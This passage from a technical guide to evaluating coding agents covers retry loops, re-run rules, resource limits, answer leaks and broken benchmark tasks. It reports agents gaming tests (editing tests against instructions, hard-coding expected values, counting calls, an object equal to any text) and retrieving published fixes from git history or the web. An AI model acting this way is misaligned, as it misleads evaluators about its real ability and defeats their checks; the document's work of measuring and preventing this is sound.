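Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper proposing an elaborate agent that had compared it with simple retry loops like theirs. Gains credited to planning or reflection might therefore have come from extra tries. The experiment shows why a new scaffold needs to be compared with plain retries at a similar cost. It can't settle whether elaborate designs help on larger tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues left that question open for SWE-bench.

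One of their loops started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one only when the example tests failed. It solved 85.0% of the problems, fewer than GPT-4 alone, because some wrong solutions from the cheaper models passed the example tests and ended the loop early.

Three of the same researchers, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), then studied this problem directly in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models retry until a benchmark's ordinary tests passed, then judged the results with a much larger set of tests. Several weaker models could not match one try by GPT-4o, however many tries they had. When the researchers also subtracted points for wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

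### How retries multiply a check's errors

Suppose a scaffold stops at the first attempt that passes a visible check, and the check accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. If the model cannot solve the task, the chance that the check accepts one of its first five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

Now take a task that the model solves 30% of the time. The check accepts a given attempt with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 33.5%, and it accepts at least one of five with probability 87%. Some of those are wrong. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the probability that the check accepts it at all. Iyengar proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer within *N* tries is

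*S* = (*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *a* is 0.30 and *s* is 0.335, so true success rises from 30% with one try to 78% with five. The chance of submitting a wrong answer also rises, from 3.5% to 9%. True success cannot exceed *a*/*s*, about 90%, however many tries are allowed.

The published score is 78% if the grader's hidden tests catch the wrong answers that the visible check accepted. If the grader has the same gaps as the visible check, it passes those answers too, and the score is 87%.

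On a whole benchmark, accepted answers also become less likely to be correct as the number of tries grows. Suppose 50 tasks are impossible for the model and it solves each of 50 others 30% of the time. With one try, the check accepts about 19 answers, of which 4 are wrong. With five tries, it accepts about 55, of which 16 are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 22% to 29% because the model keeps retrying the impossible tasks, and each try is another chance for the check to accept a wrong answer.

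The 5% depends on the model as well as the check. Iyengar measured how often wrong HumanEval solutions passed the ordinary tests and found rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is probably because a strong model's wrong answers are nearly right. Stroebl and colleagues found that solutions from weaker models are more often wrong when they pass, which is compatible with Iyengar's result because weak models write many more wrong solutions. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong solutions pass, about 3% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong solutions pass, 12% of its accepted solutions are wrong. An evaluator who changes the model therefore has to measure again how often wrong solutions pass the check.

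The calculation also assumes that each wrong attempt has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, but errors cluster. If a task's tests miss an edge case that the model always gets wrong, the first attempt already passes. Adding more checks of the same kind may not help. In one set of mathematics answers that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong ones passed at least six of eight language models acting as judges. This also matters when developers use such judges to provide training rewards.

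### When the agent can aim at the tests

The wrong answers described so far passed by accident, but an agent that can read the tests, or see which ones failed, can also write code just to satisfy them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this by changing the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, the tests also contradict each other, for example by requiring one function call to return both 4 and 5. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so a pass means that the agent's solution violated the specification.

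The main results come from 349 altered SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction not to. Others recognised the test's input and returned the expected value, or counted calls so that the same function could give two different answers. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any text.

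When Zhong and colleagues then hid the tests, passes fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access prevented cheating best in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from cheating in their own code.

Other changes had effects of very different sizes. The table gives pass rates on the conflicting tasks, where lower is better.

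| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several submissions with feedback | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Looser instructions | GPT-5 | 54% | 66% |
| Looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% |

On the original tasks with visible tests, feedback raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83%. Some of that gain may also come from cheating. Zhong and colleagues read a sample of the passes that an automatic monitor had flagged on the original tasks, and most were real cheating attempts.

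The option to stop helped far more than removing the feedback would have, at least for the two OpenAI models, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. If a scaffold responds to every failed submission by asking for another fix, the model has no honest way to end a task with a broken test.

These rates are for 2025 models and depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. On a separate set of short programming problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting tasks under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. The rates don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, where most tests are sound and the agent can't see the tests used for grading. They are more relevant to evaluation or training loops that let an agent submit repeatedly against the tests that determine its grade.

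### Running lost attempts again

Evaluators have good reason to repeat an attempt when a container crashes. The risk is that they repeat failures more readily than successes.

The scaffold study for SWE-Bench Pro V2 counts one attempt per task, with an exception described in its appendix. Dan and colleagues re-ran an attempt once, with fewer attempts running in parallel, if it had no passing grade and had either reached the 50-minute limit or been killed by an infrastructure fault. The second result replaced the first. They never replaced a pass, so a re-run could raise a score but not lower it.

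In a hypothetical example, a system attempts 600 tasks and always runs out of time on 60 of them, where the patch it leaves behind passes half the time. In the first round, it passes 30 of those 60 and 510 of the other tasks, for a score of 90%. The evaluator then re-runs the 30 timed-out tasks that failed, and 15 pass. The score rises to 92.5%, although the system is no better, because re-running only the failures effectively measures pass@2 on those 60 tasks. If the evaluator had re-run all 60 and replaced their results, the expected score would have stayed at 90%.

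The rule can favor a slower scaffold even when it is applied equally to every system. Suppose a second scaffold also scores 90% but runs out of time on only 12 tasks, six of which fail. Re-runs add three passes and raise its score to 90.5%, so two equally good scaffolds now score two points apart because one is slower.

A gap of that size would matter for two of the three models in the study, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds for these models was significant, with Kimi K3 scoring 1.7 points (11 tasks) higher in OpenCode than in Pi, another open-source scaffold. Dan and colleagues don't report how many attempts they re-ran, so it is unclear whether the rule contributed to that lead. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds, a gap that is much harder to explain by re-runs. In the main evaluation, 78 of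 Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the time limit and 65 of them passed anyway, so re-running the other 13 could have added at most two points.

The rule is reasonable in one respect, because many attempts running in parallel can slow each other down and contribute to timeouts. But it also gives another attempt to agents that were simply too slow, and it uses the grade to decide which agents get one. *ThunderSync* has a stricter protocol that allows a re-run only after an infrastructure fault, keeps every re-run in the record and counts an exhausted budget as a failure. If a task can't run at all, the evaluation stays incomplete, so nobody can improve the score by dropping the task.

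Even that protocol can bias scores slightly upward. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that struggling agents run longer, so a fault is more likely to interrupt them. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 scaffold study, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median solved one. Suppose a system would pass half its attempts without faults, but faults interrupt 10% of the attempts that would pass and 20% of those that would fail. Of every 85 attempts that finish, 45 pass, so re-running the interrupted ones until they finish gives a score of about 53%.

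*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* handles interrupted runs by discarding the whole block of 25 and starting again. This helps when one event, such as a reboot, interrupts every unfinished run at once, because the quick successes are discarded too. It doesn't help when faults affect runs independently, because a block then counts only if every run in it avoids a fault, and short runs are still more likely to do so.

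An evaluator can avoid most of the argument over how to count retries by publishing two scores, one that counts every lost attempt as a failure and one that uses the results of re-runs, along with the number of re-runs for each system. If two systems rank in the same order on both scores, the choice of counting rule hardly matters for that comparison.

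## Setting time, memory and step limits

Evaluators have to stop agents that run too long. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) used typical limits for SWE-bench Verified of 250 steps and two hours per task, and counted any attempt that ran over two hours as unresolved. The machine also has limited memory, disk space and processing power, and some scaffolds cap the cost of an attempt.

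Limits keep a stuck agent from running for days. They also lower the score of a system that would have solved the task with a little more time or memory. Models and scaffolds use these resources at very different rates, so the same limit can lower one system's score far more than another's.

### What counts as a failure

Evaluators disagree about whether an attempt that reaches a limit can still pass. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data science benchmark, records a timeout even if the agent has already written a submission. *SWE-Serve* (2026), which tests agents on software that runs AI models, grades whatever the agent had produced when it reached the limit.

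The choice matters more on some benchmarks than others. Most of the Gemini 3.8 Flash runs that timed out on SWE-Bench Pro V2 passed anyway, so the TML-Bench rule would have cut that model's score by about ten points. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that only 11.8% of timed-out attempts on Terminal-Bench passed.

Evaluators also need to decide what a time limit covers. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) sets separate limits for preparing the environment, the agent's work and the final checks. A timeout during the agent's work counts as a failed attempt, while a timeout during preparation or checking counts as an infrastructure error. With a single time limit, a slow download could make an agent fail before it started.

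An attempt that reaches a limit might still have failed with more time. In *SWE-CI* (2026), a benchmark of long-term code maintenance, weaker models tended to use all 20 turns without finishing, while stronger ones finished early. Extra time helps more with unfinished work than with wrong work. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of agents that write tests, longer time limits let many more of the tests run but did not fix the faults in what those tests simulated and checked.

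Loosening a time or step limit can raise an agent's score by at most the share of attempts that failed at the old limit, provided the agent otherwise works the same way. In SWE-Serve, 2.4% of attempts failed this way, 15 at the 210-minute limit and 27 at the 350-step limit.

### Minutes, steps and money

When a task has a time limit, the score depends partly on the speed of the model's server. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic notes that a slower server lets the model take fewer turns before the timeout. The company has also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the servers slow down under heavy traffic, but it has not measured this effect.

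A step limit doesn't depend on server speed, but it favours models that pack several operations into one command. Zhou and colleagues ran all their models in mini-SWE-agent, and the Qwen models took many more turns than GLM-4.7-Flash. A cost limit favours cheap models, and its effect changes whenever providers change their prices.

Scaffolds also differ in which limits they offer. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents 2,400 seconds per turn in both of its scaffolds. It also limited them to 120 commands and $5 in mini-SWE-agent, but OpenCode has no built-in step or cost limit. *SpecPath* (2026) set a $0.25 limit in one scaffold but had no equivalent in OpenHands, so it compared results only within one configuration.

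An agent may also waste its budget because it doesn't know how much is left. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* found that agents tended to use up all their commands exploring and then submit nothing, so it added a count of used commands to every tool result. Without such a counter, a step limit partly measures whether the agent can guess when to stop.

### How memory changes Terminal-Bench scores

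*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) is the most careful test of machine limits. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The difference came from how the two setups enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster reserved exactly the recommended amount and killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard used a provider that allowed short spikes above that amount.

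Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1×) to no cap.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1× to 3× | 5.8% to 2.1% | About 2 points, not significant (p = 0.40) |
| 3× to no cap | 2.1% to 0.5% | Almost 4 points |
| 1× to no cap | 5.8% to 0.5% | 6 points (p < 0.01) |

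Up to 3×, the extra resources mainly prevented containers from crashing during brief spikes in resource use. The score changed little, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Preventing such crashes makes a benchmark more reliable without making its tasks easier.

Above 3×, the extra resources changed what the benchmark measured. Errors fell by only 1.6 points while the pass rate rose by almost 4, so more than half of the gain must have come from something other than avoiding errors. Anthropic attributes it to the agent being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some models start by installing several large Python packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library,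 which needs far less memory.

Tight limits favor solutions that use few resources, while generous limits help agents that use tools that need more. Anthropic considers both worth testing, but a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states the limits.

The result also shows that counting killed containers can understate the effect of a memory limit, because the limit may make a single command fail, or rule out an approach, without ending the attempt.

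The overall effect is better established than the threshold at 3×. About a third of the 6-point gain had already appeared at 3×. This smaller gain was not statistically significant, so it could be real or noise. Anthropic gives no separate significance test for the step from 3× to no cap. Its other models showed effects in the same direction but of different sizes, and it has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

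The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each with up to five times the baseline memory, and the score rose by 1.54 points. If those runs were about as noisy as the repeated Qwen Code runs described earlier, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from chance alone, so the gain is probably real. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, which would explain the smaller effect.

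Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

### How time limits change comparisons between scaffolds

Time limits can have a much larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex and in Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold. At the default time limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and GPT 5.4 mini about 30 points lower.

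They then allowed up to 32 times as long, which closed the gap for GPT 5.4 and shrank it to 5 points for GPT 5.4 mini. Most of the original gap therefore came from attempts in Terminus-2 that ran out of time.

Timeouts were common in other scaffolds too, accounting for more than half of all failed attempts at the default limits. The share ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI (Google's scaffold) to 68% in Claude Code. Each scaffold ran a different set of models, so these shares don't show which scaffold is slowest. They also exclude attempts lost to infrastructure errors, which were about 27% of the total.

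The abstract describes the scaffold's effect as "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound". This is fair if capability means what a system can do with plenty of time. The longer runs show that a reader would be wrong to conclude from the default scores alone that GPT 5.4 can't solve a fifth of the tasks in Terminus-2.

Speed still matters to someone who is waiting for a fix. For these models, Codex is the better choice for a team that needs results within the default limits, even though Terminus-2 would eventually catch up. *TML-Bench* sets limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds because it treats producing a quick first solution and improving it over time as different capabilities.

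The size of the gap at the default limits may also depend on the reasoning setting. Buchanan and colleagues ran the OpenAI models at "xhigh", which makes them think longer before they act. At a lower setting, fewer attempts might have timed out, and the gap might have been smaller.

More time doesn't always close a gap between scaffolds. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 minutes per task, excluding time spent in queues, to write checkers, which are programs that find a particular kind of bug in source code. He, Wang and colleagues then calculated what the pass rates would have been under shorter limits by counting only the attempts that finished within each limit.

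| Time limit | GPT-5.6 in Hermes Agent | GPT-5.6 in OpenCode | Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.7% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| 20 minutes | 19.3% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| 30 minutes | 22.3% | 28.3% | 36.0% |
| 40 minutes | 23.0% | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| 50 minutes | 23.0% | 31.7% | 45.3% |

For GPT-5.6, the gap between Hermes Agent and OpenCode grew from about 2 points to almost 9. By 50 minutes, GPT-5.6 in Hermes Agent had finished a compiling checker for every task, so a longer time limit would not have helped it. In this case, the scaffold affected the quality of the finished work.

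The time limit can also change which model scores higher. In OpenCode, GPT-5.6 leads Claude Opus 4.8 at 10 minutes but trails by almost 14 points at 50 minutes. However, He and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with shorter limits, and an agent told it had only 10 minutes might have worked faster.

### How Terminal-Bench set its limits

In 2025, most Terminal-Bench tasks had a five-minute limit. That September, OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its agent OB-1 that seemed to put it at the top of the leaderboard. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had used a 30-minute limit for every task. This gave OB-1 more time on 75 of the 80 tasks, the same time on two and less on three.

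The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote and said they believed the company had acted in good faith. By 10 September, the company had resubmitted its results with the correct limits, and OB-1 was back in first place. Its lead therefore did not depend on the extra time, although the announcement doesn't show how much the score changed.

Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* later listed the episode as cheating, which it defines as any change to the benchmark that gives the submitter's agent an advantage. That definition can include honest mistakes.

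Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* requires entrants to use the default time limits, but companies can choose other limits for scores they publish themselves. In *Motif 3*, a technical report on a language model, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each Terminal-Bench 2.1 task at least two hours and up to 250 turns. They disclosed these limits, but readers can't compare the result directly with a leaderboard score.

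The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the default time limits. It scored 92.1% when Anthropic raised the limits to four hours, roughly four times the baseline, and used the corrected tasks being prepared for version 2.1. GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same changes. Anthropic made both changes at once, so the scores don't show how much of the gains came from the extra time.

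For version 2.1, the maintainers raised limits that had been too tight even for a known correct solution. They allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed, or an amount close to the task author's original proposal. Tasks can therefore be solved within the limits, but an agent may need much longer than the reference solution because it has to explore the code, reason about the problem and recover from mistakes. In Buchanan and colleagues' study of version 2.1, most failed attempts still ended in timeouts.

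Terminal-Bench's maintainers used agent runs to set the limits for version 4.0, which Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates to August 2026. Following Anthropic's method, they ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit.

The strongest models now rarely or never time out, and most of their remaining errors are refusals or responses that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the time limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A limit that is high enough for most models can lower the score of one that works slowly or writes a lot.

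An eight-hour limit also removes most of the reward for speed. Two systems can get the same score even if one takes ten minutes per task and the other takes six hours, so evaluators should report time and cost as well.

### A procedure for choosing limits

The evaluator first needs to decide whether a deadline is part of what the benchmark should measure. If a product must return a fix within ten minutes, the evaluation should have a ten-minute limit. If the limit is only there to stop runaway attempts, the evaluator can choose it as follows:

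1. **Run with ample headroom.** Give every system, including the slowest, far more time, memory and steps than it should need. For each attempt, record how long it took, how many steps it used and how much memory it needed at its peak.

2. **Find where the score stops depending on time and steps.** Use these records to calculate each system's score under lower limits, as He and colleagues did. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, raising the limit from 5 tool calls to 10 improved scores, but raising it to 15 made little difference. Check every system separately, because an average can hide a slow one. Across all 21 systems in *CheckerBench*, the last ten minutes added 2.25 points on average, but they added more than 5 for Qwen3.8-Max in Hermes Agent. Then confirm the chosen limits with new runs, since agents may behave differently when they know about a deadline.

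3. **Set guaranteed and maximum memory separately.** The guaranteed amount should cover the reference solution and the tests with some margin. The maximum, at which the system kills the container, should leave room for brief spikes. Test several maximums with new runs, because extra memory can change which approaches work. Anthropic found that three times the recommended amount was a reasonable maximum for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other benchmarks may need a different one.

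4. **Report how often attempts reach each limit.** For every system, give the number of attempts that ended at the time, memory, step or cost limit, and how many of them passed. Publish the limits themselves and how the machines enforced them.

Anthropic suggests choosing the guaranteed and maximum amounts so that the scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. With few runs, this test is too easy to pass. Suppose an evaluator makes 445 attempts at each setting, five on each of 89 tasks, and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.1. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a real gain of 3 points would usually look like noise. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and run enough attempts to rule out a larger one.

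If one system reaches a limit much more often than another, the evaluator should rerun both with a looser limit before attributing the gap in their scores to the model or the scaffold.

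## Isolating the agent from the answer and the grader

Most tasks in SWE-bench and its successors are bugs that a public project has already fixed, so a correct patch exists before the agent starts. Any way for the agent to reach that patch during the attempt is a leak, and a pass may then show only that the agent found the answer. An agent that shares a container with the grader may also be able to change how the grader behaves. Isolating the agent can prevent much of this, but it doesn't help when a scaffold's authors supply the answers or when a task's tests are wrong.

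### How the answer reaches the agent

If the project in the `parse_duration` example fixed its bug years ago, an agent with internet access could read the accepted change on GitHub, or install a newer release of the library and read the function there. It might also find the benchmark's own data. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, checked its evaluation runs for such behaviour in mid-2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes one agent that found an online copy of SWE-bench with hidden tests and reference patches.

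The container can hold the answer too. Benchmark builders usually copy a project's whole repository and reset it to the version before the fix. Git, the program that stores the project's history, keeps the later versions unless the builders delete them. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of the AI company Poolside, reports finding these later versions in SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual. Fixing the official containers doesn't change copies that evaluators have already downloaded. SWE-bench had removed the later history from its containers, but Cursor was still using older ones.

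Other files can reveal the answer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. Sometimes the container contains only a hint. In one of Cursor's tasks, based on a 2019 bug in the program jq, the container included a newer copy of jq in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

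Looking things up is often legitimate. Developers read documentation and the source code of their libraries, but they can't read the fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. CAISI makes this distinction with the term "solution contamination", which means information that the agent wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. Some cases remain unclear. In one Terminal-Bench task about graphics, an agent found a related program on the website of the program's author. The program had inspired the task but was not a copy of the answer, and Adams and colleagues point out that relating a problem to similar solved ones is an important engineering skill.

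### How much leaks raise scores

The best way to measure a leak is to run the same system on the same tasks with the leak open and then closed. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, although some might have failed on a rerun even with GitHub available.

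*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a separate repair of the same benchmark, allows for this by counting changes in both directions. Dan and colleagues report that when it blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Random variation alone would produce similar numbers in each direction. The net loss of 171 tasks would be about 23 percentage points if the score covered all 731 tasks.

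Cursor reran SWE-Bench Pro after removing the repository history and restricting internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor also used a model to review all 731 of Opus 4.8's original trajectories without showing it which had passed. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the fix.

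That 63% overstates how much the score was inflated. Multiplied by the pass rate, it implies that Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks after retrieving the fix, but its score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve fixes. The model could apparently pass roughly three quarters of those tasks anyway. In the V2 case, the corresponding share was about two thirds. An evaluator who marks every pass that followed retrieval as a failure will therefore underestimate what the model can do. A sealed rerun gives a better estimate, although it also takes away legitimate uses of the web.

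Leaks can change how systems rank as well as their scores. These are some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, with the reasoning setting in brackets.

| System | Usual setup | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.6 moves from last place to third, and Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.7 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.6. Cursor has a commercial interest because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. But it also reports that its own model's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the results more credible.

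### Why some systems use leaks more than others

Liu and Han discarded their early runs on SWE-bench Verified for this reason. With network access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%) and almost always edited a file afterwards. Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. The two groups may have involved tasks of different difficulty, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much fetching the fix inflated scores.

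Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often than older ones. The comparison of Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 supports this, as does CAISI's finding of few cases in its logs from 2025 models. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, CAISI's review tool identified only two solutions in which a model had read a newer version of the code, both by OpenAI's o3. But the trend isn't steady. Claude Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8, yet when Dan and colleagues left the network open for it, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts and downloaded the task's own repository in 25.

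The scaffold may explain part of the variation. Jain notes that agents tried to find answers more often when prompted to keep working without stopping. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) used their own scaffold, which prompts Claude models to make dozens of tool calls per task and could have a similar effect. They found that leftover history in the public SWE-Bench Pro containers inflated the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model with a small drop in one scaffold will have a small drop in another.

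Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects in a container with no network and no later history. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some searched the repository's history first and then the rest of the file system. Gui counted only deliberate searches and excluded routine browsing of the history, even if it happened to show later changes. The agents couldn't edit files, so they may have searched more than agents that could try out a fix. If the pattern holds elsewhere, leaks inflate scores most on the tasks that separate strong systems from weaker ones.

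A sudden improvement on one benchmark can be a warning sign. Over one weekend, a model that Poolside was training gained about 20% on SWE-Bench Pro and reached roughly 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't risen in the same way. Adams and colleagues traced the jump to the model's use of leftover repository history, a shortcut that training had apparently rewarded.

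### When the scaffold's authors supply the answer

In all of these cases, the model found the answer itself, but a scaffold can also supply it. Terminal-Bench treats the two differently in its *leaderboard integrity update*. When a model exploits a loophole, most often by finding a solution online, Terminal-Bench calls it "reward hacking" and scores that attempt 0. When a submitter cheats, for example by giving the agent information about specific tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole entry.

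The update lists three cases besides the altered time limits in OB-1's first submission. OpenBlock Labs said it had not known that altering the limits counted as cheating.

| Entry | What Terminal-Bench found | Developer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, from OpenBlock Labs | Encrypted solutions inside the agent's program | A public apology | Removed |
| Pilot, from QuantFlow | The agent's setup uploaded each task's tests | An accident, caused by reusing code from its internal testing | Removed, with an invitation to resubmit |
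| ForgeCode | In several attempts, the agent fetched a solution from the internet and put it in the instruction file it writes at the start | None reported | Affected attempts rescored to 0 |

The ForgeCode case falls between the two categories. Terminal-Bench lists it as cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking. An early step in the scaffold brought in the answer, and the instruction file then carried it into the rest of the attempt. The update doesn't establish whether the developers intended this. Their intention makes little difference to a reader of the leaderboard, because an attempt that began with the solution isn't evidence of problem solving.

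Terminal-Bench now requires submitters to provide the trajectory of every passing attempt. An AI judge reads the trajectories, and submitters can challenge its findings. Harbor, a framework for running agents on benchmarks, has published 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench 2 attempts for testing such judges. Of these, 469 are labelled as cheating by the scaffold and 373 as reward hacking by the model. These figures don't show how common either problem is, because one research team that studies cheating contributed most of the attempts.

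Trajectories help only if they are complete and accurate, but the submitter controls the software that records them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) argues that no improvement to a grader can stop a developer who is determined to secretly give the agent the answers. Benchmark maintainers can get stronger evidence by running the submitted agent themselves on tasks that its developers have never seen.

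### When the task is at fault

An agent can also get the wrong grade without any leak or cheating if the task itself is broken. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken, based on two reviews of the same 286 tasks, which an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision; the total was 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and the total was 249, or 34.1%. Neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

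Three of the four kinds of fault that OpenAI found can make a correct solution fail. The tests may demand one particular implementation, the instruction may leave out something the tests require, or the instruction may point to the wrong behaviour. In the fourth kind, the tests check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the agent-assisted review found.

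Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) for V2. They sorted these 480 by the fault that the main change to each task addressed.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grader or container | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the instruction | 119 | 22 |
| Tests that check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction that gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction that contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
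| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66% overstates how many tasks had serious problems, and OpenAI's estimate of 30% is a better guide. For 223 of the tasks in the 66%, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole suite. This prevented crashes and timeouts, but many of those tasks would usually have been graded correctly without it. Another 15 tasks were reworded in ways that didn't fix any fault.

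When an instruction didn't match a test, the engineers corrected the instruction and never the test, because changing the test would have changed what the task measured. A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch then had to solve the task from the new instruction. The team kept the task only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The engineers also didn't write new tests, so they discarded nearly all tasks whose tests checked too little.

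Some of these repairs had clear effects. The old grader could fail if an agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 attempts this way, but none with the new grader. The 27 tasks with corrected instructions include 18 that no system had solved in their original version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

Faulty tasks can change agents' scores without much effect on their ranking. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The repairs raised scores by up to 12 points, but the order of 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the original and repaired versions.

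A leaked answer can hide a faulty task. If a test accepts only the original developer's choice of function name, an agent that copies the original patch passes, while an agent that writes its own correct fix may fail. Exposure to the problem during training can also hide the fault. OpenAI found that models exposed to a SWE-bench Verified problem during training were more likely to pass, because they had learned details that the tests required and the instruction left out.

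The drop in score after an evaluator closes a leak may therefore overstate how much the agent depended on copying, because some of the new failures may be correct solutions that a faulty test rejects. The V2 team blocked GitHub before it had finished its repairs, so some of the 114 lost passes may be correct solutions of this kind. An evaluator who closes a leak should also read the attempts that fail only afterwards, since they may reveal faulty tasks.

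### How many tasks an agent can pass without solving them

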